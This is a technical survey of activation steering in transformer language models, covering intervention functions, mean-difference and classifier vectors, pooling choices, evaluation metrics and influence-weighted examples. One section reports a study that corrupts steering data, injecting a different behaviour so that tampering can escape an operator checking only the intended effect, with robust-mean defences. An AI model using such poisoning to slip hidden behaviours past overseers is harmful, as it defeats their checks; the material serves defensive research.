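# Activation steering: estimating intervention functions from source and target inputs

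## What activation steering does

Activation steering changes how a neural network behaves as it runs, without altering its weights, the numbers set during training. As the network turns an input into an output, it computes a series of intermediate vectors called activations. Steering modifies some of these vectors, and the rest of the network works from the modified values. Researchers have used the technique to make language models write less toxic text, keep to a topic or answer more truthfully, and to change the style of generated images.

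The change to the activations usually comes from examples. Someone collects inputs that show an unwanted behaviour and inputs that show the desired one, runs the network on both sets, and records the activations. They then look for a function that turns activations from the first set into activations like those from the second.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by looking up a vector for each one. From then on it keeps a running vector for every token, the residual stream, and a stack of blocks revises that vector one after another. These blocks are the model's layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the revision at layer $\ell$ as a sum:

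$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are the outputs of the block's two modules. The attention module combines information from the current token and the tokens before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) works on one token at a time. Before each module, there is usually a normalisation step that recentres the vector's entries and rescales them to a standard spread. After the last block, the model normalises once more, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

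Each module adds to the residual stream without replacing what is already there, so a change made in the middle persists. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the stream as the only channel between layers and between token positions. A vector added after layer 10 is therefore part of the input to every later layer, and attention carries its effect to later tokens. In Gemma2-2B, an open Google model used in many steering experiments, the vector has about 2,300 coordinates.

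Some steering methods alter the residual stream directly, while others alter the output of an attention module, an MLP or a normalisation step before it joins the stream. "Activation" means the vector at any of these sites.

### Source set, target set and intervention function

In the running example of toxic language, the source set holds toxic sentences and the target set holds non-toxic ones. The sets can be very small. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses 32 sentences of each kind from Jigsaw, a public dataset for training toxicity classifiers. The method does not need pairs, so a toxic sentence does not have to have a non-toxic counterpart.

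They write the unsteered network as a chain of functions,

$$o = f_{L+1}(f_L(\cdots f_1(x)))$$

where $x$ is the input, $o$ the output, and each $f_\ell$ the stretch of frozen network between one intervention site and the next. Steering inserts a map $T_\ell$ after each of the first $L$ stretches:

$$o = f_{L+1}(T_L(f_L(\cdots T_1(f_1(x)))))$$

The map $T_\ell$, also called the intervention function, takes an activation and returns a vector of the same length, so that the next part of the network can accept it. If $T_\ell(a) = a$, the activation at that layer is unchanged. Many methods intervene at only one layer.

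The simplest map adds a fixed steering vector: $T_\ell(a) = a + \lambda v_\ell$. A common choice for $v_\ell$ is the difference of means, the average target activation minus the average source activation. The strength $\lambda$ has no natural upper limit in this form. Other methods blend the original activation with the mapped one, $(1-\lambda)a + \lambda T_\ell(a)$, so that $\lambda = 0$ switches the intervention off and $\lambda = 1$ applies it in full.

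Now the estimation problem. Let $x^i$ be the toxic sentences and $y^j$ the non-toxic ones. Run the toxic sentences with the maps switched on, and call the result at layer $\ell$ the steered source activation, $\hat a_\ell^i = T_\ell(f_\ell(\cdots T_1(f_1(x^i))))$. Run the non-toxic sentences through the untouched network to get the target activations $b_\ell^j$. The maps should make the two collections alike at every layer, which one can write as

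$$\min_{T_1,\ldots,T_L} \; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta\big(\{\hat a_\ell^i\}, \{b_\ell^j\}\big)$$

with $\Delta$ some measure of the distance between two collections of vectors. A great deal hangs on $\Delta$. If it compares only averages, adding a constant is enough to bring it to zero. If it compares whole distributions, including how widely each coordinate varies, a constant will generally fall short. Methods also differ in whether they minimise the whole sum at once or treat each layer as a separate problem.

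Alongside the first requirement, *Steering by Influence* (2026) states a second, which is that the map should disturb activations unrelated to the concept as little as possible, so that the model can still reason. The formula above has no term for this second requirement. Rodríguez and colleagues can add a penalty that pushes the maps towards leaving activations unchanged, but they set it to zero in their main toxicity comparison. In practice, researchers mostly fit the maps to the first requirement and check afterwards whether they also meet the second.

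### Why matching activations is only a stand-in

Users steer activations to make a model write fewer toxic sentences, but the objective uses only texts that the model processes as input, not texts it generates. The method therefore assumes that whatever separates toxic from polite text inside the network during processing also influences what the network generates next. This assumption often holds, but the objective does not guarantee it.

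The two sets can also differ in unintended ways. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as differences that can end up in a steering vector. If the toxic sentences are mostly short and the polite ones mostly long, a map that matches the activations perfectly will also carry over the difference in length. Improving the match won't help, because the problem is in the examples.

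A map trained on a few dozen sentences also has to work on everything else the model might process. When Rodríguez and colleagues trained their 2025 maps for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000, the model's general performance gradually got worse, which they attributed to overfitting. So the model can get worse even as the objective on the training sentences falls.

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Weights to Activations* that even clear success in changing a model's behaviour does not show that anyone has captured the reasoning behind it.

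### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Ostermann and colleagues compare steering with fine-tuning and prompting, the two familiar ways of adapting a model. Fine-tuning continues the training and changes the weights, which suits a lasting change across all inputs. Prompting changes the input text. It takes little effort to try, but results can vary widely with the phrasing, and some instructions have the opposite effect. Apple's *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* gives the example of image generators that draw a pink elephant when the prompt tells them to leave it out. Steering changes activations, which suits temporary or conditional changes because an operator can turn the strength up, down or off without retraining. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which an ordinary API doesn't provide.

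Activation steering is closely related to fine-tuning. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that, to a first-order approximation, a small change to the weights is equivalent to a shift in activations, although the equivalence may fail for large changes. Some steering maps can be merged into the weights of a neighbouring layer, so the steered model runs as fast as the original.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models and found that no activation steering method had a stronger effect than their prompting baseline without also having greater side effects.

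### From one prompt pair to whole distributions

The idea predates large language models. Ostermann and colleagues trace it to image generators of the 2010s, in which moving an internal vector along a fixed direction changed a facial expression. They also trace it to the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a single unit whose value controlled whether a language model wrote positive or negative text. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier for each attribute to shift a language model's activations. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors by running a separate optimisation for each one.

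In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, which requires no optimisation. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, they run the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtract one set of activations from the other, and add a multiple of the difference while the model processes a new prompt. They were surprised that this worked, since training had not prepared the model for it. Within the year, contrastive activation addition replaced the single pair with an average of the differences over many pairs, and inference-time intervention derived its vector from a classifier. All of these methods add a fixed vector that does not depend on the activation it is added to.

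Later methods matched more than the average. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) recast steering as optimal transport, the theory of how to move one probability distribution onto another most efficiently. Its method, Linear-AcT, rescales each coordinate as well as shifting it. LinEAS (NeurIPS 2025), the method that used 32 sentences a side, trains the maps for all layers together with one loss. Work since then has moved towards interventions that depend on the activation they are applied to, such as *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026).

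### How researchers measure the result

Toxicity experiments mostly use *RealToxicityPrompts*, a dataset that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built by taking 100,000 sentences from a large collection of English web text, 25,000 from each of four toxicity bands, and cutting each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, and the model supplies the rest. They scored toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Their main measure was the probability that at least one of 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, this probability was 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on non-toxic ones.

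The Linear-AcT and LinEAS experiments use the same prompts but report a toxicity rate. The model completes 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, and the rate is the percentage of completions that a different classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, flags as toxic. In the 2024 paper, Linear-AcT lowers Gemma2-2B's rate from 4.17% to 0.56%, which the paper reports as a 7.5-fold reduction. That is a drop from about 42 flagged completions per run to about 6. The size of the reduction depends heavily on how toxicity is judged. When Rodríguez and colleagues used a Llama 3 model as the judge instead, the rate fell from 13.42% to 4.14%, a little over threefold.

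Toxicity classifiers also make systematic mistakes. Gehman and colleagues cite evidence that these classifiers overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or is written in African American English. A steered model could therefore lower its toxicity score partly by avoiding such text.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_N$ it is

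$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(t_j \mid t_{<j})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 14 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Steering papers use perplexity in two ways. They measure the steered model's perplexity on a fixed set of Wikipedia sentences to test whether it still predicts ordinary text, and they use a separate, unsteered model to compute the perplexity of the steered model's output, which tests fluency. For Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, the Wikipedia figure rises by about 6%, from 13.98 to 14.79, while the figure for generated text rises by about 20%, from 6.68 to 7.99. Reporting only the Wikipedia figure would therefore understate how much the intervention disrupts the model.

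*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a knowledge test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. In the usual format, the model first receives five worked examples, and its answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. Steering researchers care about the drop from the unsteered score rather than the score itself. Because the test scores only one token per question, it can miss damage that builds up over a long generated passage.

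These measures need to be read together. Contrastive activation addition, applied at every layer of DeepSeek-7B, had the lowest toxicity rate in the LinEAS comparison, 0.07%, but it also raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 8.49 to above 1,000 and lowered MMLU accuracy from 48.31% to 23.14%, slightly worse than guessing. Rodríguez and colleagues discarded this result because random sentences are not toxic either. To avoid such cases, the 2024 comparison reports each method at the strength that gives the lowest toxicity while raising Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1. Because this limit is absolute, it allows a larger relative increase on Llama3-8B (about 11%) than on Gemma2-2B (about 7%), whose unsteered perplexity is higher.

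## How source and target inputs become activation samples

Before fitting a map, researchers choose the modules at which to record activations and reduce each input to one vector per module. With $n$ inputs on each side, each module has source vectors $a^1, \ldots, a^n$ and target vectors $b^1, \ldots, b^n$. Many methods fit the map using only these vectors, so the map depends on which sentences researchers include and which tokens they take activations from.

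### From a sentence to a vector

A hook, a small piece of code attached to a module, copies the module's output each time the model runs. EasySteer, a toolkit that Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built on the inference engine vLLM, automatically finds and wraps a model's layers when the model loads, so users do not have to write separate hooks for each architecture.

The recordings are large. Gemma2-2B has 52 normalisation steps that follow an attention module or an MLP, and each outputs 2,304 coordinates per token. A 30-token sentence therefore produces about 3.6 million numbers at these steps, and 1,400 such sentences produce about 5 billion. Pooling over tokens reduces each sentence to about 120,000 numbers.

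The choice of module affects both toxicity and fluency. On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT reached a toxicity rate of 0.56% with maps on the normalisation steps that follow the modules. With maps on attention outputs, the rate was 0.90%, but the text was more fluent, with a perplexity of 7.24 instead of 7.99. Rodríguez and colleagues found normalisation steps the most suitable sites in general. Their explanation, which they call naive, is that recentring and rescaling keep the activations of both sets within a reasonable range, which makes the map more reliable. Llama3-8B has no normalisation after its modules, so they used its attention outputs for toxicity.

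### Pooling over tokens

Activation Addition, contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention keep only the last token's vector, which can carry information from every earlier token through attention. Linear-AcT averages over all tokens. A few older methods take the maximum of each coordinate over the sentence, so the resulting vector can combine values from many tokens and may not resemble any activation the model has produced.

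Rodríguez and colleagues compared four pooling rules for Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, at full strength:

| Pooling | Toxicity rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.17% | 53.06% |
| Mean | 0.70% | 51.87% |
| Last token | 0.47% | 48.49% |
| Maximum | 1.80% | 47.01% |
| Minimum | 0.77% | 45.85% |

Last-token pooling gives the lowest toxicity, but it beats the mean by about two flagged completions per thousand, which is close to the variation between runs. It also lowers MMLU accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the mean. Maximum pooling is worse than the mean on both measures, and minimum pooling has similar toxicity but lowers accuracy by 7.2 points. Mean pooling looks like the sensible default here, although these results cover one method on one small model.

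### Fitting to one vector, steering every token

The map comes from one vector per sentence, but the steered model applies it to the activation of every token. For an affine map on one coordinate, $T(a) = wa + c$, this does less harm than one might expect. If $a_1, \ldots, a_K$ are the values at the $K$ tokens of a sentence and $\bar a$ is their average, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w a_k + c) = w\bar a + c.$$

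Mapping every token therefore moves the sentence average exactly as fitted. With positive $w$, the same is true of the maximum, the minimum and the last token. Each pooling rule controls only the quantity it keeps. After maximum pooling, the peaks of toxic sentences line up with the peaks of polite ones, but the fit doesn't constrain where $w$ and $c$ move the other tokens. This may be why maximum pooling damages the model more.

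Mean pooling can give a $w$ that is wrong for tokens, because $w$ is fitted to sentence averages but applied to individual tokens. Suppose the averages have a standard deviation of 0.4 in the source set and 0.2 in the target set. The fitted $w$ will be about 0.5, and the map will halve the differences between tokens within a sentence, even if tokens vary just as much in polite text as in toxic text. A constant shift avoids this problem because its $w$ is 1.

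Pooling also affects which activations the map changes. When suppressing a concept, Rodríguez and colleagues apply the map only to values between the smallest and largest they observed in the pooled source samples, since they trust it less outside that range. Token values usually vary more widely than sentence averages. If a coordinate's averages run from −1 to 1 and its token values from −4 to 4, many token values will stay unchanged.

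The image experiments have the same mismatch, because the fit uses an average over all positions in the image but the intervention acts on each position. With Xu and colleagues' toolkit, a user can at least restrict the intervention to particular tokens or positions, or to either prompt processing or generation.

### Before or after the behaviour appears

The last token represents different things depending on where the text stops. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) always steered by adding a vector during generation, but varied the text and token positions used to compute that vector. They tested three instruction-tuned models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters on 20 behaviours, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry, refusing to answer or talking nonsense, with 16 prompts for each. To get a vector for emoji-heavy writing, for example, they recorded activations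 from an instruction to use emoji followed by a question, from the same text followed by an emoji-filled answer, or from the answer alone. A judge model counted a response as a success only if it showed the behaviour and was readable.

| Text recorded | Last token | Mean over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

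The answers gave the weakest vectors when used alone, even though they plainly display the behaviour. Ye and colleagues explain that at the end of an unanswered prompt, the model has processed the instruction and is about to act on it, whereas the activation at the end of a finished answer mostly reflects what the text already contains.

On 16 completion tasks, such as giving the antonym of a word, activations from just before the answer steered far better than averages over text that included it. In these tasks, the model has little left to do once the answer has appeared. Another test used vectors averaged over instruction, question and answer. Removing their component along the "about to act" direction lowered success by 8 to 22 percentage points, so these vectors had worked partly because of that component.

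The success rates are somewhat inflated because they are the best results over a grid of layers and strengths. But when the researchers chose the layer and strength on one set of questions and tested on another, using the last token of the instruction and question still gave success rates 20 to 29 points higher than using the answer-only average.

This does not necessarily contradict the pooling results for Linear-AcT. Rodríguez and colleagues used finished sentences, where the last token may be just a full stop, and their case for the mean rests on MMLU, which Ye and colleagues did not measure. The findings about the inputs themselves are harder to reconcile. By Ye and colleagues' account, finished toxic comments should be poor inputs, yet maps fitted to them reduce toxicity several-fold. Ye and colleagues tested only added vectors that *induce* a behaviour, so their finding may not extend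 to maps that suppress one.

### Matched pairs and unpaired sets

The inputs in a matched pair differ only in the behaviour, such as the same question with a true answer and with a false one. Unpaired sets are two separate collections, such as toxic comments and polite ones. Rodríguez and colleagues use both kinds. For image styles, they take 2,048 captions as the source set and the same captions with style tags added as the target set. To make a model write about football, they take 700 sentences that mention football and 700 random sentences about other things.

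To see what pairing does, suppose that an activation is the sum of a part due to the behaviour and a part $s$ due to everything else, such as topic, length and phrasing. The difference of means is then

$$\bar b - \bar a = v + (\bar s_{\text{target}} - \bar s_{\text{source}}),$$

where $v$ is the effect of the behaviour. In matched pairs, the shared question contributes equally to both averages and cancels, even if there is only one pair. In unpaired sets, it cancels only if the two sets have the same mix of questions or topics, and then only approximately, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the mix differs, the bracket settles at some fixed value. Collecting more data in the same way then only measures the bias more precisely.

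Suppose a coordinate is 2 units higher in sentences about sport, and 60% of the toxic comments and 10% of the polite ones are about sport. Sport then contributes $2 \times (0.1 - 0.6) = -1$ to the difference of means at this coordinate, so the steering vector will push the model away from sport as well as from toxicity.

Averaging activations over tokens can make the result depend on text length. Suppose a coordinate is 100 on the first token of any text and 0 on all others. Its average is 10 over a ten-token text and 2 over a fifty-token text, so two sets that differ only in length appear 8 units apart on that coordinate.

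Pairing source and target inputs does not cancel differences that are consistent across pairs. If the true answers are always longer than the false ones, the estimate still includes the effect of length, no matter how closely the questions match.

Results from Ye and colleagues suggest how much close matching helps. Their strongest prompts contain an instruction, three worked examples, and a final question with the start of an answer, cut off just before the target word. On Gemma-2-9B, averaging the activations at that point without subtracting anything gave a success rate of 28.8%. Subtracting activations from neutral prompts with the same layout raised it to 60.1%. Subtracting the activation for the same final question and answer opening, without the instruction and examples, raised it to 86.3%. The three methods ranked in the same order on Qwen and Llama. The closest match is still imperfect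 because one prompt is much longer than the other, but the subtraction removes a lot that the two have in common. On Gemma, their activations have a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same direction.

Pairing source and target examples helps because both sets then contain the same questions. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, point out that averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as averaging each set and then subtracting, so shuffling the pairs would not change the result. Linear-AcT also discards the pairing, since it sorts the source and target values of each coordinate separately and matches them by rank.

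### How many examples

Sample sizes vary widely between methods. Activation Addition uses a single pair of inputs, LinEAS uses 32 source and 32 target sentences, and *Steering by Influence* uses 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments.

The number of samples needed depends on what the map has to match. The error in an average falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the estimated mean of a coordinate is typically off by about 0.18 standard deviations with 32 samples and 0.03 with 1,000. If the map also rescales, the standard deviation must be estimated too. For samples from a bell curve, the typical error in that estimate is about 13% with 32 samples and 2% with 1,000. The extremes are even harder to estimate, which is one reason Rodríguez and colleagues leave values outside the observed range unchanged.

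More data often helps very little. *Steering by Influence* compares 32 with 1,024 examples on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. With the larger sample, accuracy with ordinary Linear-AcT maps rose from 24.5% to 25.6% on Gemma-2-2B and from 27.4% to 28.4% on Llama-3.2-3B. The sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points, so these gains may be noise. Accuracy with LinEAS hardly changed. The comparison probably understates the value of new data, because many of the 1,024 examples must repeat a question with a different answer. Each map trains on only half of the questions, about 400.

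### Mislabelled and corrupted examples

Researchers often generate contrastive examples automatically, and some will be wrong. Anderson and colleagues tested how such errors affect steering with a difference-of-means vector. They deliberately corrupted up to 40% of the 800 training pairs for each of six behaviours from Anthropic's evaluation sets, including power-seeking and survival instinct. Steering mostly kept working until 10–20% of the pairs were corrupted, and could deteriorate sharply beyond that.

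A little arithmetic accounts for most of what they found. If someone swaps the labels in a fraction $p$ of the pairs, the expected vector is

$$(1-p)v + p(-v) = (1-2p)v.$$

The vector keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its length at $p = 0.2$ and to 20% at $p = 0.4$. If random characters replace both members of a pair, that pair contributes roughly nothing, and the vector shrinks to $(1-p)v$. The measured vectors followed this pattern, getting shorter while their angles barely changed. Raising the strength $\lambda$ afterwards can undo most of the damage.

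Replacing pairs with examples of a *different* behaviour is more dangerous, because the result, $(1-p)v + pu$, turns towards the other behaviour's vector $u$. In several of the experiments, the model then showed more of the injected behaviour while the intended steering still worked reasonably well, so an operator who checked only the intended behaviour could miss the tampering. In some cases on the two larger models, however, the injected behaviour did not increase. Anderson and colleagues also ran a 100-question version of MMLU, and the scores barely changed.

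One defence was to replace the ordinary mean with Lee and Valiant's robust mean, which finds the centre of the data and gives less weight to points far from it. With up to 30% random text in the data, the resulting vector matched the one from clean data. The robust mean also recovered much of the length the vector lost after label swaps. It failed in some cases where the injected behaviour resembled the intended one, because it treated genuine examples as outliers. Most other robust estimators did no better than the ordinary mean, probably because there are more coordinates than examples and the activations don't follow the bell-shaped distribution those estimators rely on. A tenfold larger dataset didn't solve the problem either.

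### Weighting examples by influence

Even in a clean dataset, some examples represent the concept better than others. In a set of toxic comments, one may be a threat while another is labeled toxic for a single swear word. An ordinary average counts both equally, whereas *Steering by Influence* weights each example by how strongly it supports the concept.

The method first needs a measure of the concept. An AI model writes neutral sentence openings $x$, each with one completion $y_+$ that expresses the concept and one completion $y_-$ that does not. For giraffes, "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall" continues with either "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". The score for each opening is

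$$\phi = \frac{1}{|y_+|}\log p(y_+ \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_-|}\log p(y_- \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the completion. The score rises as the model comes to favour the concept. The gradient of $\phi$ with respect to the weights gives the small weight change that would raise it fastest. The method scales each gradient to length 1 and averages them into a vector $q$.

It then computes an influence score for every example $z$ in the concept dataset:

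$$I(z) = -q^\top (G + \delta \mathbf{I})^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

Here $L(z)$ is the model's loss on $z$, $G$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in its weights, $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, and $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The score estimates, without any training, how much $\phi$ would rise if the model trained a little more on $z$. The inverse reduces the contribution of weight changes that would disturb many other predictions.

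The matrix $G$ is far too large to compute exactly, so EK-FAC is used to approximate it, restricted to the MLP weights and based on 100 extracts from Wikipedia. EK-FAC treats each weight matrix separately, so the total score splits into one score per layer. An example can therefore count heavily at one layer and hardly at all at another.

Finally, the method standardises the scores within each layer to $\hat I_m$ and converts them into weights:

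$$w_m = \frac{\exp(\hat I_m / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\hat I_k / \tau)}.$$

A very large temperature $\tau$ gives all examples equal weight, and a very small one puts all the weight on a single example. The weights apply to the target set when inducing a concept and to the source set when suppressing it. An example with weight 0.1 counts as a tenth of its set in the fit. The method has two versions, IF-Act, which is built from Linear-AcT, and IF-LinEAS, which is built from LinEAS.

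The evidence for weighting is strongest on toxicity. On Gemma-2-2B, a judge model classified 34.4% of outputs as toxic without steering, 9.5% with LinEAS and 1.8% with IF-LinEAS. MMLU accuracy was 52.0% for both steered versions, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose slightly, from 32.4 to 34.6. On Llama-3.2-3B, weighting reduced the toxic share from 10.1% to 5.2% without lowering MMLU accuracy. The advantage was smaller on *RealToxicityPrompts*, where the same judge classified 3.4% of Gemma's outputs as toxic with weighting and 4.1% without it. Toxicity measured by the RoBERTa classifier was slightly lower without weighting.

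IF-Act damaged the models much more than Linear-AcT did. On Gemma, it lowered toxicity from Linear-AcT's 8.3% to 3.1%, but MMLU fell from 52.4% to 43.8%. When the task was to make Gemma write about everyday objects, it raised the success rate only from 70.8% to 72.1%, while MMLU dropped from 46.6% to 26.7%, close to guessing. On Llama, it broke the model and almost never induced the objects. This may be partly because IF-Act concentrates its weights on a few examples. In a test with 1,000 toxicity examples, the weights in the middle layers were equivalent to weighting only about 10 to 100 examples equally, so the map is estimated from much less data than the size of the dataset suggests.

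The main comparisons all use full strength, so some of the gain could come from weighted maps steering more strongly. *Steering by Influence* leaves a comparison at equal perplexity or MMLU to future work. This explanation is less likely for IF-LinEAS on toxicity, where its side effects were close to those of LinEAS, but it remains plausible for the results on everyday objects.

The influence calculation, which takes a lot of compute, may also be unnecessary. A score that takes less compute would measure how far each example's activation lies along the average difference between concept and non-concept completions. The two scores rank the toxicity examples quite differently (rank correlation 0.32), so influence contains different information. However, the researchers did not steer with weights from the simpler score, which might have worked just as well.

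## Constant shifts: mean differences, classifiers and principal components

Four methods from 2023 steer with a constant shift, $T(a) = a + \lambda v$. They differ mainly in whether $v$ comes from a single pair of prompts, an average over many examples, a linear classifier, or a principal component (the direction along which a set of points varies most).

### Activation Addition: one pair of prompts

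Activation Addition needs only one target prompt, such as "Love", and one source prompt, such as "Hate". The algorithm in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens and subtracts the activations at the input to one layer:

$$v_k = b_k - a_k, \qquad k = 1, \ldots, K,$$

where $k$ is the token position. The original algorithm therefore keeps one difference per position, which is slightly richer than the single last-token vector described earlier. When a user's prompt arrives, the method adds $\lambda v_k$ to the activations at the matching positions, normally at the start of the prompt. The change reaches later tokens only through attention.

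Subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings" gives a wedding vector for GPT-2-XL. With this vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Steering had a much smaller effect on toxicity. On OPT, an open model from Meta, it lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised the perplexity of the generated text from 8.9 to 13.8.

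### Contrastive activation addition: the difference of means

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds of multiple-choice questions, so that the quirks of any one pair matter less. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. The activations at the letter's position are $b^i$ and $a^i$, and the steering vector is their average difference:

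$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (b^i - a^i) = \bar b - \bar a.$$

During generation, the method adds $\lambda v$ at one layer to every token after the user's prompt.

The two versions of a question differ only in the answer letter, so subtracting their activations cancels topic and phrasing but not the letter. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations could always be separated by letter. Suppose the target answer is A in a fraction $q$ of the questions, and $u$ is the difference between an A activation and a B activation. The average difference then contains $(2q-1)u$, which is zero only if $q = 1/2$. If 70% of the target answers were A, the vector would contain $0.4u$ and push the model towards the letter A.

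Activations separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. The researchers tried steering at every layer, using 50 held-out questions per behaviour. The effect peaked around layer 13 in Llama 2 7B Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version. On the larger model, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction by humans was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with $v$ added and 0.45 with $v$ subtracted. Adding the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

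The formula needs only the two averages, so it also works on unpaired sets. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) uses it under the name mass-mean probing, with the vector pointing from the mean activation of false statements to the mean activation of true ones.

### Inference-time intervention: the normal of a classifier

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered individual attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention module. Each head produces its own short vector, and the module combines these vectors into its output. The researchers ran LLaMA-7B on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs built from TruthfulQA and recorded every head's vector at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell true answers from false ones:

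$$p(\text{true} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta^\top a}}.$$

The vector $\theta$ is normal to the classifier's boundary between the two classes, and moving along it raises the predicted probability of "true" fastest. The best head's probe classified 83.3% of validation examples correctly, while many probes did no better than chance.

The method ranks the heads by accuracy, keeps the top $K$ and shifts each of them at every generated token:

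$$T(a) = a + \alpha \sigma \theta.$$

Here $\theta$ has length 1, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along $\theta$, and $\alpha$ is the strength. A given $\alpha$ therefore moves every selected head by the same number of standard deviations. Since the module combines its heads linearly, the intervention still adds a constant vector to the residual stream at each layer with a selected head. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, the intervention raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

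The name "inference-time intervention" is ambiguous because Li and colleagues tried more than one direction, including the difference of means. Panickssery and colleagues describe the method as shifting along the difference of means, but *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) uses the name for shifting along the normal to the classifier's decision boundary. These two vectors can point in quite different directions.

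A classifier only has to separate the sets, so its normal can differ from the direction the model uses to represent a feature. *The Geometry of Truth* describes a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, with the two not at right angles. The unrelated feature interferes with any measurement along the truth direction, so logistic regression tilts its normal away to avoid this. The difference of means stays on the truth direction as long as the unrelated feature is equally common in both sets. In the paper's experiments, the mean difference classified about as accurately as other probes, and intervening along it had more influence on the model's output.

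*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares probes that predict a continuous quantity with a direction found by distributed alignment search, which intervenes on activations to learn which direction changes the output. Ordinary least-squares probes lay 85–90° from that direction, so they were almost unrelated to it. Probes trained with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, lay 26–29° from it. The theory behind this result does not cover logistic classifiers, which Li and colleagues trained, but the result is a good reason not to trust a probe just because it predicts well.

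### Representation engineering: principal components

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, looked for directions without labels. To study a concept such as morality, they put each text into a template question about how much of the concept it contains, and recorded the activations. To study something the model does, such as answering honestly or lying, they compared prompts that require the behaviour with reference prompts that don't. They then computed the first principal component of the differences $d^i$ between pairs of activations.

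Ordinary principal component analysis subtracts the average before it looks for variation. Applied to the differences $d^i = b^i - a^i$, this removes $v$, the very thing the other methods estimate, and finds the unit vector $w$ that maximises

$$w^\top \operatorname{Cov}(d)\, w.$$

The result is the direction in which pairs *disagree* most about the effect of the behaviour. Zou and colleagues avoid this by flipping the sign of every other difference. The average of the flipped differences is then close to zero, so subtracting it removes almost nothing, and the method maximises

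$$w^\top \big(\operatorname{Cov}(d) + vv^\top\big)\, w.$$

The extra term pulls the answer towards $v$, strongly if $v$ is long compared with the variation between pairs. EasySteer, a toolkit by Xu and colleagues, offers an equivalent version that subtracts each pair's midpoint, leaving $d^i/2$ and $-d^i/2$, and another that uses the plain differences.

A principal component has no preferred sign, since $w$ and $-w$ lie along the same line. With the wrong sign, steering would strengthen the unwanted behaviour. Xu and colleagues therefore compare the average position of each set along $w$ and reverse $w$ if the target set's average is lower than the source set's.

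### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The source mean is $(0,0)$, the target mean is $(2,2)$, and both sets have covariance $\operatorname{diag}(1,4)$, so the second coordinate varies more than the first.

The difference of means is $(2,2)$. For bell-shaped data with a shared covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has a normal proportional to

$$\Sigma^{-1}(\bar b - \bar a) = \left(\tfrac{2}{1}, \tfrac{2}{4}\right) = (2, 0.5).$$

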